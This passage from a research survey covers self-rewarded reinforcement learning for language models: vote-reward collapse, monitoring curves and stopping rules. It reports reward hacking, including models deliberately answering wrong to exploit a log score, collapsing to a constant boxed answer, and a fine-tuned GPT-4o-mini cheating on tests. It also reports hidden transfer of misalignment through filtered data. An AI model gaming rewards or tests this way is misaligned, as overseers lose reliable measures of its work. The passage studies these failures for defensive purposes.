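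If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is highest when it states $q=p$, and it then equals

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

The model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success, and improving that chance raises the reward further. A model that is right 60% of the time averages a reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it always claims to be certain.

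The logarithmic score also favours honest forecasts, but it has no lower limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how a model can exploit this. With that score in place of the Brier term, the best average reward is

$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so the model does better on hard problems by giving one.

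Damani and colleagues observed this behaviour on a toy task of choosing one of several options. With the logarithmic score, the model almost always chose an invalid option and stated zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4% and its stated confidence differed from its success rate by about two percentage points on average. When the reward is the logarithm of the reference answer's probability, a model cannot gain by failing on purpose, because moving probability away from that answer lowers the reward.

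## Watching a run for collapse and deciding when to stop

A reward computed from a known answer measures the same thing throughout training. Votes and confidence scores come from the policy, so each update also changes later rewards. In long runs with such rewards, accuracy usually rises and later falls, while the reward keeps climbing. Whoever runs the loop has to notice when accuracy starts to fall and have a copy of the model saved from before that point.

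### How repeated voting narrows the policy

Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy for a fixed vote multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. He and colleagues apply this step again and again, each time measuring the penalty from the latest policy. If $p_k$ is the probability of the majority answer after $k$ rounds, then

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}\le e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

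The two sides are equal only if a round reaches the best policy, and a single gradient step goes only part of the way. In the eight-rollout example, the wrong answer, 12, starts with a probability of 50%. With $\beta=1$ and full steps, three rounds have this effect:

| Rounds | Probability of 12 | Probability of 15 (correct) | Chance that eight rollouts contain no 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% | 2% |
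| 1 | 73% | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 88% | 9% | 47% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% | 75% |

The convergence theorem of He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability by a non-negligible amount. Under these assumptions, the majority answer's probability approaches 1 geometrically. With full steps, the total probability of all other answers is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, or about 0.37 when $\beta=1$. Responses that reach the majority answer keep their original proportions to one another, and the probability of every other response approaches 0.

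To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four maths problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same throughout, and its share of the rollouts rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

The theorem explains the loss of variety but does not predict a fall in accuracy. If the majority answer to each training problem never changed, accuracy on those problems would end at the starting model's maj@k, which is usually higher than its avg@k. A model that ends up less accurate than it started must have switched from a correct majority answer to a wrong one on some problems.

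*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes such losses to the model weights that problems share. A change that shifts all answers the same way, such as a preference for one number, receives vote rewards from every problem at once, whereas a change that affects one problem receives only that problem's reward.

A simple case shows how a small shared preference can grow. Suppose half the problems lean towards answer A with strength $h$, the other half lean equally towards B, and training strengthens a lean at speed $F(h)$. Now push every problem slightly towards A, by $\delta$. The first half lean more strongly and the second half less, so the average push towards A changes at the rate

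$$\tfrac12\big[F(h+\delta)-F(h-\delta)\big]\approx F'(h)\,\delta$$

The push toward collapse grows if strong preferences strengthen faster than weak ones, and fades if they strengthen more slowly. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* derives this condition for a model with many problems. In its experiments, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again.

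### The rise and fall in experiments

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems with either vote rewards or gold rewards. For the first part of training, the model trained with vote rewards scored as well as or better than the one trained with gold rewards on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. After that, the vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark scores fell.

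They then varied the settings to see whether tuning could prevent the fall. The default run used 64 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt, a temperature of 1.0, one update per batch and no KL penalty. It stayed stable for a full pass through the data, about 270 steps.

| Change to the default | Effect |
|---|---|
| 64 small updates per batch | Collapse within 20 steps |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | Collapse within 180 steps |
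| 16 rollouts per prompt | Collapse within 220 steps |
| Temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 | Unstable labels |
| Temperature of 1.2 | Longer stability, lower peak |
| KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later |

Making many updates from one batch is harmful because the rewards soon come from an outdated policy. In an extreme test, He and colleagues made 1,024 updates from a single batch. The vote reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three benchmarks dropped to zero.

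More rollouts make each vote less noisy, but they also made collapse happen sooner, which He et al. attribute to a stronger majority signal. A setting that improves the labels at the start can therefore shorten the time the run stays useful.

They attribute the KL penalty's weak effect to its conflict with the vote reward, which made training more erratic. The penalty may also have been too small. With $\beta=0.005$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about $7\times10^{86}$, so even a penalty measured from the original model would let the model become nearly certain.

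Combining the most stable settings delayed collapse until about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data. He et al. call collapse inevitable, which goes a little further than their evidence supports. Reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout the run for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the reasoning of a much stronger one, but was near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model of the same size.

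#### Five rewards, three kinds of failure

The same model failed differently depending on the reward. It declined most slowly with voting and self-certainty, and did not collapse within one pass with either. He et al. suggest that voting avoids some problems because it depends only on the final answer and so never rewards particular wording.

Rewarding the probability of the whole response favours short responses, and the model became confident and ever terser.

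Both entropy-based rewards used a per-token average, and both led to repetition. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5 per token, and the model adds 400 tokens of repeated text with an average of 0.01. The overall average falls to 0.11, so the reward improves greatly although the solution has not changed.

A model that grades its own work can fail by approving everything. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls this always-yes collapse and gives two reasons to expect it. A model tends to be most overconfident about the responses it finds easiest to write, and because writing and grading share the same weights, an update that changes how the model writes can also make it grade more leniently.

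*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) extends the question from mathematics to programming. It lists reward hacking, reduced exploration and collapse as the known risks when confidence and correctness diverge. The divergence is easier to see in programming, because running a sample of the programs against tests measures accuracy independently of the model's confidence.

#### Small training sets

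He and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 prompts per step, so the model saw the smallest set 600 times and the largest just over once. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but in runs with 512 or more, the vote reward diverged from true accuracy. Three random seeds at each of the three smallest sizes gave the same result.

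At the end of training on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was only 0.057. With 512 problems, it was about twice that. He et al. conclude that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, whereas a large set pushes it towards changing its general behaviour. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* likewise finds that collapse grows with the size of the training set, as well as with the entropy of the starting model.

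The result helps explain why test-time training, which often uses a few dozen problems, looks safer than training on a large collection. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then held steady on both that test and AIME 2024. Training is also stable because the model stops learning from a problem once all its rollouts for that problem agree.

### Sudden collapse in self-rewarded training

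In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues saw a much more abrupt failure. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition problems, with 16 prompts per step and 32 rollouts per prompt. Accuracy on three other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about twice its starting level and three quarters of the level eventually reached with gold rewards. Then the vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped, and accuracy collapsed.

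By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by a boxed 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal solution to the task they set, since a policy that always gives the same answer always matches the majority vote.

Entropy fell in He and colleagues' runs as the model became more certain, but it shot up in the other study's sudden collapse because the text before the boxed answer was almost random. Monitoring only for low entropy would have missed this second failure, which was the worse of the two.

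Problem difficulty seems to affect when the decline begins. On the easier MATH problems, the same model showed a similar decline only after more than two passes. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, agreeing on an arbitrary answer is easier for a model to learn than solving the task.

### When correct answers leave the samples

Average accuracy can rise while a model loses the ability to solve particular problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues tracked each problem separately through TTRL. Their "extinction window" is the early period when the correct answer still wins some votes, before training on a wrong majority removes it from the samples.

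On MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong, the correct answer at first won the vote in about 58% of steps, but by the last third of training it almost never did. Selecting problems by their final outcome made some decline inevitable, but few degraded problems recovered later.

Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems degraded and only 0.7% were newly learned. The degraded share depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, it was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

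The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The degraded problems reportedly lost 63 percentage points of accuracy on average, which alone should have lowered the benchmark score by about 34 points. But the score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, and the reported changes on the remaining problems are far too small to make up the difference. The study is therefore stronger evidence that correct answers can disappear permanently than it is of how often this happens.

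Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, as an early warning of collapse that needs no labels. It typically rose early in training, then dropped as votes settled, before test accuracy fell. While the flip rate was high, 41.1% of Llama's samples on MATH-500 contained the correct answer; after it dropped, only 3.3% did.

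A falling flip rate can mean that the model is collapsing or that it has learned the right answers, because votes settle in both cases. The time when the rate is falling is also the last period in which intervening may help. Checking the model's answers against known correct ones is the only way to tell whether intervention is needed.

### What to log

These experiments point to a small set of curves that together cover the failures seen so far.

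| Curve | In a run that is going well | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a small labelled set | Rises, then levels off | Falls while the reward rises |
| Vote share | Rises gradually | Jumps, or nears 100% on hard problems |
| Share of responses with a readable answer | Stays high | Drops |
| Response length | Settles | Keeps shrinking, or grows to the limit |
| Token entropy | Falls slowly | Moves sharply in either direction |
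| Most common answer across different prompts | Stays rare | Spreads to unrelated problems |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Grows slowly | Jumps |
| Flip rate | Falls as labelled accuracy rises | Falls while labelled accuracy stalls |

The vote share can be misleading when some responses have no readable answer. Shafayat and colleagues counted votes only among readable responses, which is sensible for choosing a label. But if only two of 32 responses are readable and they agree, that method gives a vote share of 100%. Dividing by all 32 gives 6%, which describes the model's behavior much better.

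Comparing answers across prompts takes almost no extra work and catches the boxed-1 failure. A vote share near 100% could mean that the model has mastered an easy set, but if the same number wins on a geometry problem, a probability problem and a sum of fractions, the model is probably ignoring the questions. Reading a few complete responses at each checkpoint would also reveal this, along with repetition and padding that a curve may not show.

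With a self-grading model, the approval rate replaces the vote share. A rising approval rate is a good sign only if accuracy on labelled problems also rises.

### When to stop

Every label-free curve in the table can look much the same in successful and failing runs for a while, so the decision to stop has to be based on accuracy on the labelled set. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of their training problems, about 174, and used accuracy on them to choose when to stop. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so it was close to its best when they stopped.

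A set that small gives a noisy estimate. With one response per problem and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points. Sampling several responses per problem reduces the noise, and using the same problems in every test makes changes easier to see. The labelled problems should resemble the training problems in subject and difficulty, or the damage may not show up in the results.

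A workable routine is to test the model every 20 steps or so, save a checkpoint each time, and return to the best checkpoint if labelled accuracy stays clearly below its best value for two tests in a row, ending the run there. A simultaneous jump in vote share and KL divergence, or a sudden change in length or entropy, justifies an immediate test. Runs that take many updates from each batch need more frequent tests, since the fastest collapse He and colleagues reported took under 20 steps.

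Stopping also makes sense when nothing has gone wrong but nearly every vote is unanimous. The model then has little left to learn from its prompts, and further steps only add a risk of drift. The Model Collapse Step comes far too late to use as a stopping point.

### Remedies that change the labels or the prompts

The most direct way to break the feedback is to keep the labels fixed as the policy changes. Shafayat and colleagues stored one set of majority votes from the starting model and trained on those. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, and accuracy was similar. A model that answers 1 to every question is then rewarded only where the stored label is 1, which removes the incentive for that particular collapse.

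Frozen labels still include wrong ones, which the model can learn. The gradient comparison in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* showed that they also become less useful as the policy improves. Freezing the labels therefore makes training more stable but gives up some of the possible gain.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on only the easiest third of the problems. They selected these either by the starting model's true pass rate or by its vote share, which doesn't require reference answers. Neither version collapsed in three passes, and both came close to the accuracy of gold training on the full set. Qwen3-14B-Base, trained on the same easy problems, did not collapse either.

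The vote reward on the easy set soon settled around 0.9, so there was little left to optimise. Choosing easy prompts delayed collapse beyond the length of the experiments, but Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that it could still happen with more training.

Supplying fresh prompts does not prevent collapse. In a run by He and colleagues with 32 rollouts per prompt, the model collapsed within 180 steps, after seeing at most 11,520 of about 17,000 problems and none of them twice. Shafayat and colleagues' model also passed its peak before it had seen every problem once.

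A large, varied set of prompts helps unrelated voting errors cancel out early in training, but later it gives the model more chances to earn rewards with the same shortcut. Stopping early with such a set takes advantage of the cancellation and limits how often the shortcut is rewarded.

### Remedies that change the reward

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, keep the vote but trust it less. Their method has three parts:

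- Every answer serves as a possible label, with a weight that depends on its share of the votes.
- If even the leading answer has too few votes, all the rewards become zero and every rollout receives a penalty.
- Each prompt has a fixed weight based on how well the starting model's answers agreed.

In the eight-rollout example, an ordinary vote gives each of the three correct rollouts, which end in 15, an advantage of −1. If each answer is instead weighted by its vote share, each correct rollout gets −0.06, each rollout ending in 12 gets +0.16, and the one ending in 9 gets −0.46. The update then barely penalises the correct answer, although it still favours the wrong answer, 12. *RESTRAIN* uses a more elaborate weighting function, whose steepness controls how much the leading answer counts.

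Yu, Su and colleagues trained two models on 14,000 maths problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six maths and science benchmarks.

| Training signal | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 | 19.2 |
| Fresh votes (TTRL) | 42.2 | 30.6 |
| Frozen votes | 43.1 | 32.8 |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 | 35.8 |
| Gold rewards | 51.4 | 39.6 |

RESTRAIN nearly ties with gold rewards on the Qwen model largely because of one benchmark, MMLU-STEM, where it scored 80.9% and gold training scored 73.7%. On the other five benchmarks, RESTRAIN averages 44.9%, which is below gold rewards (46.9%) but still well above TTRL's plain voting (38.7%).

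In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues attribute sudden collapse to rewarding weak majorities, which their penalty is meant to prevent. The benchmark scores support the method as a better training signal, but they come from finished models, so they don't show how the method would behave over several more passes. The fixed prompt weights are a more specific safeguard against collapse, because the policy cannot raise them by becoming more confident. In the paper's experiments, fixed weights worked better than weights updated during training.

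TTRL-Guard, Lin and colleagues' remedy, reduces the reward while a problem's flip rate is high and gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. In the eight-rollout example, the answer 15, with three votes, would qualify. Once a contested problem has settled, the method randomly skips some of its updates so that a later correction is still possible.

TTRL-Guard raised the average over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. On the Llama model, the share of degraded problems fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, so the method reduces the loss of correct answers but doesn't prevent it. Lin and colleagues expect it to work best when the starting model solves 30% to 70% of the problems, and warn that its settings may not transfer between datasets.

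#### Two-stage votes

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, look for answers that remain popular after the model has been made to doubt its first choice. The policy produces one set of rollouts. A temporary copy then takes a single training step that lowers the probability of its most confident tokens, and produces another set. The label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares:

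$$S(a)=\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}$$

If 12 falls from four votes in the first set to one in the second, while 15 gets three votes in both, then $S(12)=0.2$ and $S(15)=0.375$, so 15, the correct answer, becomes the label. Rollouts that end in 12, the original majority answer, still earn half the reward.

On eight benchmarks, the average for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 27.8% with TTRL to 31.4%, compared with 31.5% with gold rewards. Qwen3-8B-Base gained less, rising from 50.2% to 50.9%, compared with 53.5% with gold rewards. In an ablation on Qwen3-8B-Base, replacing the two-stage vote with an ordinary one lowered the average over five benchmarks by only 0.3 points. Changing the rule for selecting which rollouts to train on lowered it by 2.9 points, so the two-stage vote may not be the main source of the benefit.

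These runs lasted two passes, about 220 steps. He and colleagues' most stable run took about four passes to collapse, so *Dual Consensus* has not been tested for long enough to rule out a similar late collapse. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that the method reinforces a wrong answer if both sets of rollouts favour it.

#### Novelty rewards and tool checks

EVOL-RL, from *Evolving Language Models without Labels* by Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), selects answers by majority vote and rewards novelty to keep responses varied. The novelty reward addresses the narrowing described by the convergence theorem. It may help less with the failure that Shafayat and colleagues saw, in which the text varied widely but the final answer was always the same, so it needs a separate check that the varied text is sensible reasoning. On its own, it can slow the loss of variety but does not guarantee that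 a run won't collapse.

In theory, checking answers with an external tool should be better at preventing collapse, because the result does not depend on how many rollouts agree. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to voting in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If the four rollouts ending in 12 all contain the same multiplication error, running the calculation exposes it even though they are the majority.

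A calculator check won't catch a model that has misread the question and correctly solved a different one, so a run with tool checks still needs the labelled set.

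## Checking what the trained model gained and what else it learned

The labelled problems used to decide when to stop a run can also show what the training changed, provided the starting model is tested on them with the same prompt, temperature, length limit and number of samples. The comparison needs both avg@k and pass@k, because training can raise the first while lowering the second.

Suppose a test has three problems. The first three rows of the table give the probability that a single rollout is correct. Before training, the most likely answer to problem B is wrong and has a probability of 40%. The vote row assumes enough rollouts that the most likely answer always wins.

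| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 60% | 95% |
| Problem B | 30% | 60% |
| Problem C | 5% | 0% |
| avg@k | 32% | 52% |
| maj@k, very large vote | 33% | 67% |
| pass@4 | 64% | 66% |
| pass@8 | 76% | 67% |
| pass@64 | 99% | 67% |

Average accuracy rises by 20 points because the model becomes more reliable on A and B. But it no longer solves C, which it used to solve once in 20 attempts. With four attempts per problem, the trained model is still slightly ahead, but with eight, the starting model does better.

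A higher avg@k helps someone who reads a single answer. Pass@k matters if a proof checker or test suite can pick out the one successful answer. It also matters for the training loop, because a filter gets no data from a prompt if every sampled answer fails. If avg@k rises but maj@k hardly changes, the model has mostly learned to give its majority answer more often, as happened in the vote-trained run of *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*.

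### The dispute over pass@k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with gold rewards. They tested the models on maths, programming and image questions, allowing hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

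Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made correct reasoning easier to sample but added no reasoning that the starting model lacked. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the starting model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The samples are small, but guessing does not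 explain most of the starting models' successes.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as an ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will probably solve it within 1,024. If ability means solving the problem within 1,024 attempts, training that raises the success rate to one in two adds almost nothing. For a user with ten attempts, the same training raises the chance of a solution from 1% to 99.9%. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would succeed given an astronomically large number of attempts, so a claim about what a model "can solve" needs to specify how many attempts it gets.

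The loss at high k also depends on how the model is trained. When Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained only on failures, pass@256 on MATH stayed at its starting level, and Kruszewski and colleagues got their highest pass@256 from an objective near the forward KL divergence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion for training that presents problems in a planned order. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning produces genuine gains only where pretraining has left room for improvement. If so, results from models with heavy pretraining in mathematics may understate what the same training could do on a less familiar task. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggest that larger runs and repeated interaction with an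 environment could achieve more.

A loop that supplies its own signal has less information than these gold-reward runs had. To support a claim that such a loop taught a model to solve new problems, researchers need sound solutions to problems on which the starting model failed hundreds of times. They also need to sample the starting model again, because it would solve some of these problems in a second set of attempts without any training. A model with a pass rate of 1 in 500 on a problem has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts.

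### Separating the effect of the signal from other causes

Accuracy can rise even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on one set of maths problems and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
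| Gold | The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Vote | The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | Nothing in particular, with a probability of one half | 21.4 points |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards produced a gain almost four fifths as large as the 27.1 points from voting, so the gain from voting is not strong evidence for voting on its own.

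Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0%, improved substantially only with gold rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8%, improved only with rewards that carried information about correctness. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and found that it worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others. Zuo and colleagues reported gains for a Llama model, so voting can work outside the Qwen family. But a result from Qwen alone is weak evidence that voting will work on other models.

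Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its responses. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, although it had no way to run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share with code to around 90% or more. Simply making responses open with a sentence about using Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to 64.4%, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's to 15.2% and OLMo2-7B's to 7.8%.

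Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping, since these rewards have an average advantage of zero and should not favour any habit on their own. With the usual limits, an update can raise a token's probability to at most 1.2 times its old value and lower it to at least 0.8 times. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but it can reach its lower limit of 0.72. Clipping therefore restrains penalties for likely tokens more than rewards for them, so random rewards strengthen what the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

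Random rewards don't help every Qwen model on every task. In Chaudhry's experiment on integer operations, they lowered accuracy.

#### Contamination

A model that saw a benchmark's problems and answers during pretraining may need little further training to recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination. Its controls include random rewards, inverted rewards that reinforce wrong answers, and labels taken from incorrect majority votes.

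Results on newer problems fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues' model gained 15.3 points with gold rewards and about 10 with format, incorrect or random rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, gold rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. AIME 2025 may also be harder, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model had memorised AIME 2024.

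*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network and identifies layers that, it says, switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats every question that changed from wrong to right during training as leaked, so it assumes part of what it is trying to explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that none of its datasets appear among the listed training sources of Qwen2.5-Math, and finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. A list of sources cannot rule out copies of the same problems elsewhere in web data, so testing on newer problems is safer.

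Training problems can also overlap with test problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* compared the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500 with about 29,000 training problems and found one exact copy and two near copies. Leaving these three out did not materially change its result.

#### A set of control runs

Each control run addresses a different explanation for a gain:

| Control | What it measures |
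|---|---|
| Random reward | The gain from the optimiser and the model's habits |
| Format-only reward | The gain from finishing responses and presenting answers properly |
| The best prompt available, without training | The gain that needs no training |
| Gold reward at equal compute | The gain the training problems make possible |
| Another model family | Whether the gain depends on one family's pretraining |
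| Problems newer than the model | Whether the model remembers the answers |

The prompt control is the easiest to overlook. Shao and colleagues found in their follow-up paper, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that irrelevant text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples.

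A run that rewards only format can also show how misleading the reward curve is. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* trained a 2-billion-parameter model this way to answer questions about charts. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value.

For a fair comparison, the gold run needs the same prompts, number of steps and sampling budget. TTRL, for example, samples 64 rollouts and trains on 32, so a gold run that samples only 32 uses less compute. The comparison also needs several random seeds. After ten steps in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, accuracy on the hardest problems averaged 34.4% with gold rewards and 32.0% with votes, but this gap was smaller than the spread between seeds.

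### Habits that pass through a filter

Even a gain that holds up under every control does not show what else the model learned. An acceptance test checks one property of a response, such as its final answer. Fine-tuning on an accepted response raises the probability of every token in it, including wording and reasoning that the test did not check.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, show how this can defeat the purpose of a filter. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one incorrect test case, which a model could pass only by cheating, for example by writing a special case for its input. When a system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests at any cost, the model cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones, removed any remaining cheats and checked the result by hand, which left 146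 honest solutions.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the system prompt. The model cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training, even though none of the training examples showed cheating. When the system prompt stayed in the training data, cheating fell.

The most likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest code. Half of the responses mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. The filter had removed the cheating but not the reasoning about it. The same data also made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with, cheated less after training on it, but still more than when they were trained with the system prompt. Azarbal and colleagues did not train on the code alone, which would have directly tested whether the reasoning caused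 the cheating. They tested only this kind of task and do not think the mechanism explains cheating by today's leading models.

STaR changes the prompt in a similar way when it removes its hints before training. The procedure can also be useful in reverse. Azarbal later generated responses with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and trained on them with a more permissive one.

### Traits that no filter can find

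A careful reader could have spotted the suspicious reasoning in the cheating experiment. But in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that traits can also pass through text that contains no visible trace of them, which they call subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the output in the required number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on it. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%.

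A second experiment closely resembles rejection sampling. The teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. It wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, and Cloud and colleagues kept only those with correct answers and no sign of misalignment. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, including recommendations of murder. The rate was below 1% for models trained on solutions from aligned teachers.

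An earlier account of the work, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), reports that neither language-model classifiers nor manual inspection reliably detected the traits in the data. The traits did not pass between most pairs of different models, though they did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point can matter. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the teacher's. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. If a student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its weights move by $\delta=\eta J^\top J\Delta$. Therefore

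$$\delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. The result covers one small step, and the movement toward the teacher's weights can be tiny, so it doesn't predict how strongly a trait will pass to the student.

Self-training meets this condition whenever each round restarts training from the original weights, as in STaR and ReST-EM. The latest policy is the teacher, the fresh copy is the student, and $\Delta$ includes every side effect of the earlier rounds. A loop that continues from its current weights keeps those side effects directly.

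#### Replications and disagreements

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in open Qwen and Gemma models, but it varied by animal and was sometimes absent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it comes from LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared in those experiments when all the weights were trainable. If that holds generally, loops that update the full model are at less risk.

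Vo and colleagues also tested whether a trait survives repeated rounds. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had it write number sequences, filtered them and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences that passed. That copy then wrote the data for the next copy, and so on for ten generations. The share of responses mentioning owls fell from 100% to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten, while the original model never mentioned them in 300 responses. Two of the three chains began with teachers chosen because most of their output passed the filter, so the rates may not be typical.

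Researchers disagree about how the trait passes from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that removing one direction from the teacher's internal activity while it writes the data prevents nearly all of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their initial weights, and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the initial weights, training data, size and architecture and found that none of them had to match. Using a different base model for the student may therefore not prevent the transfer. Paraphrasing may help, but the paraphrasing model could add traits of its own.

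#### Traits in a judge's scores

An explicit reward does not remove the risk. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train small Llama and Qwen student models to write lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge model scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. In the main experiments, the judge was a copy of the student's starting model, but with a preference for one animal. The student never received any text from the judge.

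To isolate the effect of the preference, Kim and Choi paired each run with one whose judge preferred a different animal. They measured the preference margin $B$, the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second. To a first approximation, one update changes it by

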